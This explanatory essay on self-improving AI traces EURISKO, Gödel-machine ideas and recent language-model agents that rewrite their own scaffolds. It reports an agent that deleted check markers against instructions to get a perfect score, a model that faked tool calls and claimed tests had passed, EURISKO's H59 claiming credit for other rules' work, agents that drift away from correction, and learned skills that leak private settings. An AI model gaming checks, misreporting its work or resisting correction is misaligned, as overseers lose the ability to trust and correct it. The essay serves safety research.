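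The theorem proves less than the word "unlearnable" suggests. To show that an agent will increase its flexibility without limit, Wang and colleagues have to assume a utility function that rewards flexibility directly. For other utility functions, they show only that nothing prevents it. They also assume that the data always come from the same source, and their guarantee has to hold for every possible source. Large neural networks can match random answers and still predict well on real data, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well.

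A follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies the idea to human correction. Suppose a delivery robot learns from its delivery times and from staff complaints. Acting on complaints slows it down, so giving them less weight improves its times. After several such changes, it still delivers parcels well and processes every complaint, but the complaints hardly alter what it does. A realistic agent might make these changes deliberately, because it foresees that correction would lead it away from its present goal. Wang and colleagues argue that this could also happen without such a plan, through a series of changes that each looked like an improvement.

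Wang and colleagues' evidence for this is thin. In a small experiment with artificial data, they trained one classifier for longer than another, and the two were almost equally accurate, at 91.5% for the longer-trained one and 91.7% for the other. When both then received the same corrections, the longer-trained classifier improved by 0.0044 on related examples and the other by 0.0050, with an uncertainty of more than 0.003 on each figure. Neither classifier modified itself. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy and don't offer it as proof about advanced systems. They also cite 2024 research, by a group that included Sutton, on how neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience during long training. That is better evidence that the ability can fade, but it doesn't show that an agent would remove it to raise its own score.

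One recommendation is to test directly whether the system still responds to correction after each change. The developers would give it a fixed set of corrections and measure how far its behaviour shifts, including in situations that the corrections didn't mention. If the shift falls below a set level, they would reject the change, even if the system now does its job better.

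## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics

By 1983, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules. It kept changes that seemed to work in trials, without requiring proof. It won two national tournaments, but it also went wrong in ways Lenat had not expected. Most of the evidence about it comes from Lenat's own 1983 paper, *EURISKO*.

### Why AM ran out of discoveries

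Lenat's earlier program was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which he finished at Stanford in 1976 for his doctorate. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based partly on an interview with Lenat, describes how AM worked. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and several hundred heuristics for creating new concepts and judging them. Combining sets led AM to addition, and addition led to multiplication. AM then used a heuristic for reversing interesting operations to get from multiplication to finding divisors. Using another heuristic, for looking at extreme cases, it picked out the primes, which are the numbers with only two divisors.

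After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce junk, such as the class of numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were worthwhile fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that the heuristics, which he had written for sets, were little help with numbers. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly. He then decided that the program should produce its own heuristics by applying its rules for changing concepts to the rules themselves.

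### From pages of code to labelled slots

This was much harder than he expected because of how AM edited its concepts. AM stored each definition as a short piece of LISP code. The code for "set of sets", for example, checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Lenat came to believe that AM had worked because LISP is so close to mathematics that small edits to short definitions often produce other useful definitions. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits succeeded less often.

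Heuristics were even less suitable for this treatment. Each had an "if" part and a "then" part, and many of these parts were more than a page of code long. Almost every edit produced a useless or harmful rule. Over about six years, Lenat divided the rules into many small labelled pieces called slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Many rules, for instance, printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot for final printing and moved those commands into it. The table shows some of the slots a heuristic could have.

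| Slot | What it holds |
|---|---|
| If potentially relevant | a quick test of whether the rule might apply |
| If truly relevant | a slower, fuller test |
| Then define new concepts | instructions for creating concepts |
| Then conjecture | instructions for proposing hypotheses |
| Worth | a score for how useful the rule has been |

The labels mattered as much as the length. EURISKO had information about what kind of code belonged in each slot, what it was for and how long it should take to run, so it could make changes that fitted. A companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), shows why this helps with an example about chemical spills. Three rules recommend lime for spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out and a program substitutes lye in all three, the rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid still work, because they use lime only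 to neutralise the acid. The rule for sulphuric acid fails, because lime also turns that acid into a solid that settles out, and lye does not. A program can avoid the mistake only if each rule records why it uses lime.

### The working loop

EURISKO ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory, and worked on it for minutes to days of computing time. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's list, such as "find some examples of prime palindromes". The inner loop chose a heuristic that might help with the task and ran it. Each loop ended with a review. After a heuristic ran, EURISKO recorded the time and memory it had used and the concepts it had created. If a task failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the list, together with new tasks that might make it succeed next time.

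Each concept and heuristic in EURISKO had a Worth from 0 to 1000. In a war game that Lenat used as a test, the energy gun started at 500. Tens of simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to it, and its Worth fell to 100. A separate score measured how useful the entry for the energy gun had been to the program's own research. That score fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies with other weapons and found nothing of interest.

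EURISKO was not an explicit maximiser, although Worth looks a little like utility. Other things being equal, it first ran rules that had a higher Worth, were quicker or were more specific. The Worth scores summarised past results, and other heuristics adjusted the scores.

### Rule H12

Lenat describes one self-modification in detail. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Another heuristic's rule was to generalise anything often used with success, so EURISKO added "generalise H12" to a list of tasks. When it reached this task, a further heuristic detected that the conditions in H12's quick test were joined by AND, and made a copy of H12 with OR instead.

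The copy passed its quick test much more often, but it passed the full test no more often, and the quick test ran no faster. Suppose a rule applies only when an aisle is open and a parcel is urgent. A quick test that accepts open aisles or urgent parcels sends more cases to the full test, which rejects all the extra ones. EURISKO detected that the change had achieved nothing and deleted the copy.

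It then created several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- never replace AND with OR in an "if" slot
- never generalise the slot for the quick test
- never change the main connective in any slot

One failure could not show which of these rules was the right lesson, and most of them were probably too broad. EURISKO therefore gave each rule only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second eventually became permanent. This standard for accepting changes was much less strict than a Gödel machine's. It let a useless change into the running program and relied on later results to remove it. EURISKO could have kept the wrong lesson if its records had been misleading.

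### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was at Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in its fleet tournament had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships, and the rules ran to more than 100 pages. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, so there were about 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs for a single ship. Fleet design largely decided the battles, and tactics hardly mattered.

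Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including weapons, kinds of damage and the idea of a game, and gave EURISKO a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into candidate design rules, checked them against earlier battles, and built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, EURISKO kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth slightly and tried a very different design. The process took 1,300 hours of computing. Johnson puts the number of battles at about 10,000, which works out to roughly eight minutes each.

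The game's designers had concluded from their own computer analysis that a fleet of about 20 huge ships was best, and most players brought something similar. EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost five, which left 81 against 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

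Some of the designs exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. It found another trick by accident when one side's only survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. Lenat took such a ship to the tournament, and his opponent in the final surrendered after Lenat explained that it could hold off defeat indefinitely while the other ships were repaired.

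Lenat won the 1981 tournament without having played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which ruled out many of the old designs, but some of EURISKO's general heuristics still worked. One was to go almost, but not quite, to an extreme. The new fleet was fast and had no armour, and it also won. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stopped entering.

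These were loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen, and Lenat acknowledged that they were not discoveries about naval warfare. He wanted to win under the published rules, so he thought the program had done its job. A navy that used the same simulator to design real ships would have had a serious problem, because the search did not distinguish good designs from those that exploited mistakes in the rules.

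Lenat also did a lot of the work and was, in effect, part of the evaluator. About every 12 hours of running time, he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He estimated that the credit for the win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and added that neither could have won alone. The program came up with all the unusual designs, but Lenat spotted mistakes that would have wasted a lot of computing time.

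### Chips, mathematics and its own code

Lenat's other main success was in designing three-dimensional computer chips, which took about ten times as much computing as the fleets. EURISKO generated a possible component, worked out what it did and judged whether it was worth keeping. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. A heuristic that favoured symmetry led to a small device that computes the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time, and Lenat's group used it as a building block. The chip work also depended on human help. EURISKO began with individual regions of semiconductor, but James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided that this was too detailed, and the group moved to a higher level. Some results were less practical, such as a memory cell that, according to Johnson, would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist in it.

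In elementary mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 concepts that Lenat agreed were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful kinds of slot. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to sets or numbers. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored the subject too thoroughly, or that he had represented it too rigidly.

EURISKO could also edit parts of its own program. In LISP, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, while EQ, which is faster but stricter, tests whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and began to substitute one for the other in its own code. Replacing EQUAL with EQ usually caused bugs, and replacing EQ with EQUAL was usually useless, but a few of the changes were improvements. Lenat compared a large program to a structure of thousands of pieces in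 unstable balance, where a random change nearly always breaks something.

LessWrong calls EURISKO one of the first recursively self-improving systems. It produced heuristics that helped it produce more heuristics, such as the ones that came from the H12 failure. But the results don't show improvements leading to further improvements at a growing rate, and Lenat still had to enter concepts by hand for each new subject.

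### How it escaped control

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's group were excited but could not see what made it so valuable. After monitoring it closely, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so received credit for work that other rules had done.

EURISKO generated many rules and favoured the ones that scored well, so a rule whose only effect was to raise its own score would thrive, however it arose. Johnson describes one such rule, H59, as a heuristic that had "learned how to cheat", but it need not have had any such aim. Researchers also see this kind of evaluation gaming in present systems. The group found H59 because its score was high enough to make them investigate, and they might not have looked into a respectable score of 700.

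Lenat found this kind of trick especially hard to prevent. H59 had altered only the records that the scoring code used, not the code itself. A check that gave credit only to rules that had contributed would have stopped it, but the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so another rule could have altered the check. His solution was a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify, though he did not explain what it contained.

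In another case, as part of what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. Lenat called this lucky. If the order of deletion had been random, EURISKO would have deleted on average half of the other machine-made heuristics first.

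EURISKO also caused damage through ordinary exploration. While studying LISP, it discovered the concept of an atom, one of the language's basic units of data. Some operations on atoms corrupt the system a LISP program runs in, and once EURISKO could perform them, Lenat had trouble stopping it.

Lenat had stored the three working loops in the same form as everything else so that the program could improve them, but he reported that its attempts to do so had "always resulted in bugs". Storing them that way still allowed EURISKO to give a clearer account of what it was doing, and to detect when a test was taking too long or when it might be stuck in an endless loop.

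Lenat designed EURISKO so that, in his words, "the user can request but never demand". If a user asked for a change to a concept, EURISKO put the request on its task list with a very high priority, but another task could still come first. It responded quickly to interruptions only because some of its rules called for courtesy, and these were the same kind of rules as the ones it was changing. AI researchers enjoyed watching the program keep control, but mathematicians preferred an obedient one, so Lenat made EURISKO appear obedient to them. He still deleted rules by hand each morning.

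### What critics could check

In the first detailed criticism, which concerned AM, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, which made it a poor basis for further research. Their essay, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, describes a habit in AI of building a large program and then publishing a theory of its workings that does not match the code in detail. Lenat accepted the general point and many of the details. For example, the 243 rules he had published for AM were really about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large.

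Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO. He found that AM's most celebrated step, from sets to numbers, relied on a heuristic that worked only once. It replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so any two lists of the same length became identical. Lenat, not AM, named the resulting strings of Ts "Numbers". The heuristic could do nothing further with its own output, and Haase thought rules of this kind contributed significantly to AM's running out of new discoveries.

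Lenat and Brown reassessed the programs in their 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They stressed the importance of how a program represents its concepts and asked "where the meaning really resides" in what AM found. If LISP made mathematical ideas easy to reach by small edits, some of the credit for AM's discoveries belongs to the people who designed LISP. The same reasoning applies to EURISKO's heuristics and the slots that Lenat spent years designing.

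In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) complained that Lenat had given three different explanations and tested none of them rigorously. Lenat had credited AM's success first to its heuristics and then to its representation, and in 1987 he blamed the limits of both AM and EURISKO on their lack of common knowledge. Dietterich suspected that AM's basic operations led to interesting mathematics so often that heuristics were hardly needed. He cited a program by Weimin Shen that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by applying a set of operations exhaustively.

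Lenat had some contrary evidence from a simulation of evolving animals. Random mutations made almost no progress, while EURISKO's heuristics produced rapid improvement by making related changes together, such as thicker fur with smaller ears. But the simulation dealt with a different subject from Shen's, and the 1983 paper gives no figures for it. Both could be right, because heuristics matter more when good results are rare.

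For four decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could examine EURISKO itself. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer known as White_Flame searched for file names that Lenat had mentioned in his thesis and found both AM and EURISKO in an online archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The files had been behind a password while Lenat was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running with almost no changes and published it with instructions.

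Researchers can now read the rules and test whether something like H59 could arise as Lenat described. But seveno4's page includes no repeat of the tournament or chip results. The wins were public, and a games magazine published the 1981 fleet. It is still hard to check how much the program contributed to the wins, because the code doesn't show which rules Lenat deleted or rewarded each morning.

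## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Since 2025, researchers have built programs that make the change first and then test it. EURISKO did much the same, but in these newer programs a language model writes the changes. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that this has become practical because a language model can read a program and suggest a sensible edit, whereas earlier self-modifying programs had to search through vast numbers of low-level edits.

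A language-model agent consists of a trained network and a scaffold, which is the code and instructions around the network. The scaffold determines what text the network receives, which tools it can use and what it stores. Ren and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to a network's weights. The systems described here do not change the weights.

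### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple programming agent that had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view or overwrite a file, but only the whole file at once. Their system keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
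2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

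This acceptance rule doesn't require the new agent to be any better than its parent. Scores matter in the first step, where each agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* is how many of its offspring can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.1. A new agent that solved 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. Weak agents stay in the archive because a later change may build on them. In the main experiment, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents.

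Unlike the first agent's scaffold, the best agent's could view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, whereas the first agent made only one attempt. Because it generates options, rates them and takes the best, the later agent is somewhat closer to an explicit maximiser, although the instructions were only to produce a better programmer.

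Agents could edit their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the network's weights, the tests, the archive, the diagnosis in step 2 or the formula for choosing parents.

### What the changes achieved

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench consists of real problems that people reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models that powered these agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are now old, so the comparisons between versions of the system are more informative than the scores themselves. (The Polyglot figures in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.)

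| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change made every later one less effective. The third row shows the test of recursive improvement, in which better agents become better at improving agents. When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so recursion accounts for at most 11 of the 30 points the full system gained.

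Even those 11 points are uncertain, because a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. Other evidence for recursion is that about half of the agents the full system produced could still edit code, compared with a third when the first agent made every change.

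Zhang and colleagues then tested the finished scaffolds with other models. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of tasks with the first scaffold and 59.5% with the best one. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot helped much less, raising the same model's Polyglot score from 35.6% to 36.8%. They take both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot gain seems too small to support this.

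### The agent that defeated its check

In a separate experiment, researchers used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and its results instead of making a real call. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect when a model was imitating the tool log, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding imitation and one for using tools in every call.

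One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, after changes that included deleting claims about tools it hadn't used. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check had no markers to find, so it found no imitation, but the original fault remained. Like EURISKO's H59, this agent altered the records the scoring code used, not the scoring code itself.

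The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of evaluation gaming happened more often when the agents could see it. Hiding the code couldn't prevent the gaming altogether, because the agents could still edit the part of the scaffold that wrote the log. The edit also looks like routine tidying, because it replaces the markers with a neater record of the same tool calls. A reviewer who didn't know about the check might well have approved it.

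The main experiment had a similar loophole, because the model that diagnosed failures could see the private tests for each task. An agent could have scored well by building the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that programs well will also produce good offspring. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between these two abilities. Its system evaluates an agent by the test results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

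Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks but its four offspring average 35%, while agent B solves 40% and its four offspring average 55%. The earlier formula makes A nearly twice as likely as B to be the next parent, but B is the better choice if agents are judged by their descendants. This problem is related to the utility–learning tension, because the change with the best immediate result may leave less room for later improvement.

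The system could imitate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions, if it had exact values for how productive every possible line of descendants would be. In practice it can only estimate these values from the descendants it has already produced. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system changes its architecture and control logic but not the language model. It outperformed earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using less computing power.

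*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a judge compare agents in pairs, then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results to estimate each agent's strength. An agent with twice another's strength should win two out of three comparisons between them. The resulting ranking determines which agents become parents.

### Sharing experience

In a family tree of agents, a useful discovery in one branch never reaches the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects two parents at a time and lets both learn from their combined history. Each parent receives the code changes both have made, a task that each failed, the logs and the test results. It then changes its own code, so two parents produce two new agents.

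The system chooses parents by multiplying each agent's score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty is the agent's average distance from the four agents most like it, based on which tasks each one solves. If two agents solve four tasks each and share two of them, their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. An agent that scores 60% with a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. One that scores 50% with a novelty of 0.25 gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the system favours it.

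| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 38.2% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Leading scaffold designed by people | 71.8% | 52.0% |

Weng and colleagues ran both self-improving systems with the same models and about the same number of agents, so the middle two rows are a reasonable comparison. The rise from the first row is harder to interpret because they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of each SWE-bench run, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The human-designed scaffolds ran on GPT-5, so the last row doesn't isolate scaffold quality either.

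Shared experience also helped with repairs, since an agent with a broken scaffold could consult the history of one that still worked. Group-evolving agents fixed scaffold bugs in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for the other system.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed diagnosis step and relied on programming and self-improvement being the same skill. This assumption fails for an agent that writes poetry, because a better poet is not necessarily better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, addresses this by combining a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself, in one editable program.

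The researchers tested hyperagents on programming, reviewing scientific papers, designing reward functions for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although they weren't tailored to programming. They did significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine on paper reviewing and robotics. During these runs, the meta agents gave themselves a persistent memory and a way to track performance.

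Hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing and robotics were also effective at producing agents for grading mathematics, which is the best evidence that the improvement procedure had itself improved. Nearly all of that benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent. The researchers don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, because the models, tasks and evaluation stayed fixed.

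| System | Agents can edit | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | tools, prompts, workflow | weights, diagnosis step, choice of parents, tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | architecture and control logic | weights, scoring by descendants, tests |
| Group-Evolving Agents | tools, prompts, workflow | weights, choice of parents, sharing procedure, tests |
| Hyperagents | all of the agent's code, including the procedure for changing it | weights, tests and, in the main experiments, choice of parents |

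All four systems keep the evaluator outside the code that agents can edit, as is normal in the field. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all describe improving a system against a fixed external standard while people audit the results. Improvement is strongest where a proof checker or test suite can verify the answer, and weakest where a model assesses itself.

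### Unsafe skills

A fixed programming test doesn't measure safety, so it doesn't keep an agent safe. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two agents that discover the same way round a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other finishes its task with a high score, saves the trick as a reusable skill and applies it in later work. People may then use the results of that work to train another model.

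In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this kind of deterioration "misevolution". They observed it even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. Some agents became less safe as their memories accumulated, and others introduced security weaknesses when they made and reused tools.

Stored experience can make an agent unsafe even when the experience itself is harmless. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines cases in which a stored memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The memories mainly recorded how to continue and complete a task, and contained little about when to hold back. For example, instructions for lighting something may be harmless in one household task and dangerous in another.

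Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, measured how harm passes from one task to another. They let an agent change only its library of skills, and erased its conversations and files after every task. In one example, a user asks a programming agent to set up a script that sends files of private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, somebody makes an innocent request for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends out the private settings.

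Mao and colleagues' benchmark has 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Each sequence alternates malicious tasks with related harmless ones and ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. They tested four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with up to six methods of learning skills. All four agents ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7.

In all 21 combinations of agent and method, the agents wrote unsafe skills. In 19 they retrieved one in the new session, and in 15 they caused harm there. Averaged over the combinations, they did something harmful in 13.1% of the final tasks. Agents that couldn't save skills almost never did. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%, so the harm came mostly from what the agents had learned during the malicious tasks. (The memory study found trouble from benign experience, but it looked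 at sensitive situations, while these final tasks were safe for an agent without the library.)

In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, the rate of harm was already 35.3% after three malicious tasks and reached 41.3% after nine. Learning skills also made agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a company that compared methods only by how much work they completed could easily choose an unsafe one.

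Mao and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm with SafeEvolve. Whenever the agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe passages and another may delete or narrow them but not add anything. When a task calls for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the skills by usefulness minus risk. It also retires skills that have led to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of harmless tasks. The table gives results for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods. SecureClaw is an existing security tool with fixed rules.

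| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve removed most of the harm but also some of the usefulness, because it cut steps that later tasks needed. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of the lost usefulness. The older tool, SecureClaw, prevented nearly as much harm as SafeEvolve, and its agents completed far more work. Of the 150 tasks behind each percentage, six were harmful with SafeEvolve and seven with SecureClaw. SafeEvolve's clear advantage is that its agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter in longer use because each retrieval is another chance to do harm.

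### Old scores and new rules

A self-modification can also be safe when the system accepts it and become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that check whether a user is allowed to do something. Language models edited these programs so that they would use fewer resources.

The original program checks the user's permission before every action. One edit caches the result until the version number of the user's access token changes, which saves work and passes all the tests. Then the service introduces delegated permission, which lets somebody else withdraw the user's permission without changing that number. The edited program keeps acting on the cached result after a withdrawal, while the original still works because it checks every time. The warehouse robot's two-in-fifteen rule failed the same way.

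The researchers added a rule of this kind partway through 48 runs, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program. Each of those archives already contained a correct program, but the unsafe one had a better score from before the rule was added. Retesting the archive and updating the scores solved most of the problem.

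| | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores kept | 22 of 48 | 7 | 25 of 48 | 6 |
| Scores updated | 0 of 48 | 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 |

(The original tests include the new rule. The independent ones combine events in ways that neither the models nor the selection procedure had seen.)

The result depended on which program the system retested. In a related experiment with 72 runs, the researchers required only the program used as the starting point for edits to pass the new tests, and 22 runs were still using an unsafe program at the end. No runs were still using one when the researchers instead required the program in use to pass.

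Another failure came from the seemingly cautious rule of keeping the current program when the tests reject every proposed replacement. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs, and each model proposed two repairs per program. In 14 cases across the two models, both repairs also failed, so the rule kept all 14 unsafe programs in use. Returning to the original program made all 14 safe.

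Returning to the original program worked because it was known to be correct under the current rules. If a rule change invalidates every stored program, the system has to stop until it has one that passes. Self-improvement was still beneficial with these precautions. In the main experiment, systems that fully tested every candidate, or returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing.

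### AI companies' use of their own models

AI companies also use their models to develop new ones, which is self-improvement on a much larger scale than rewriting a scaffold. According to Anthropic figures that Chen and colleagues cite, Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and people still chose most of the problems to work on. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can judge such work only by what the companies publish.

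## How each design can be controlled when it changes itself

Suppose the warehouse's managers let their robot rewrite its own software overnight. In the morning they need to check whether it still has the purpose they gave it and, if it doesn't, whether they can restore it. The table compares four designs on five questions. A hybrid is a machine that combines methods, such as a search program that uses a trained network's estimates, or a language model inside an ordinary program.

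| | Explicit maximiser | Hand-written rules | Trained network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people write down the aim? | Yes, though probably with omissions | They write rules that serve it | Only as a training score or examples | Yes, but a network may interpret it |
| Can they read it from the running system? | Yes | They can read the rules, but not always the reasons | Not reliably | In part |
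| Can they check a change before the system makes it? | By proof in theory, by tests in practice | One rule at a time | Only by tests | Exactly for some parts, by tests for others |
| Is the evaluator out of the system's reach? | Only if engineers put it there, and the system may plan a way round | Only if engineers put it there | Only if engineers put it there | Usually, in recent agents |
| Can people still correct it afterwards? | One edit is enough, but the system may have a reason to prevent it | Yes, but slowly | By retraining, with uncertain side effects | Yes, if they keep a trusted earlier version |

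### Finding the aim

An explicit maximiser's aim is in its utility function, so the managers can check whether it has changed by comparing one file with yesterday's copy. But an error in that function can spoil any decision the robot makes, whereas an error in a charging rule can spoil only decisions about charging. Better planning can make this worse, because a robot that considers more options is more likely to find one that the function scores too highly.

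An error in a hand-written rule often affects only one kind of task, but the combined effect of many rules is hard to predict. A program with 500 rules, about as many as MYCIN had, contains 124,750 pairs of rules that might interfere with each other. The rules also don't protect the purposes they were written for. For example, an engineer might make the robot wait two seconds at the loading door so that it won't hit anyone coming through. If the managers let the robot delete rules that slow it down, it will delete this one, and no other rule will flag the lost protection.

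People who train a network write only the training score or choose the examples. Researchers have read some plans and preferences from networks' activity, but they can't yet list a network's aims by inspecting it.

People can read the written part of a hybrid, but its meaning may depend on a network. Suppose the utility function rewards a robot for delivering parcels undamaged, and a network classifies parcels as damaged or undamaged from photographs. Retraining the network can then change what the robot aims for, even though the written function stays the same.

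### Checking a change in advance

If a warehouse robot rewrites itself but leaves its utility function alone, its managers know that its stated aim is unchanged. It may still behave differently, because a faster planner may find a loophole that the old one missed. Nobody can yet prove much about a machine in a real warehouse, so the managers would have to test it. With hand-written rules, an engineer can read a changed rule to see what it does by itself, then simulate some trips to look for clashes with other rules. Retraining a network alters millions of weights at once, and an engineer would learn almost nothing from reading them, so testing is the only option.

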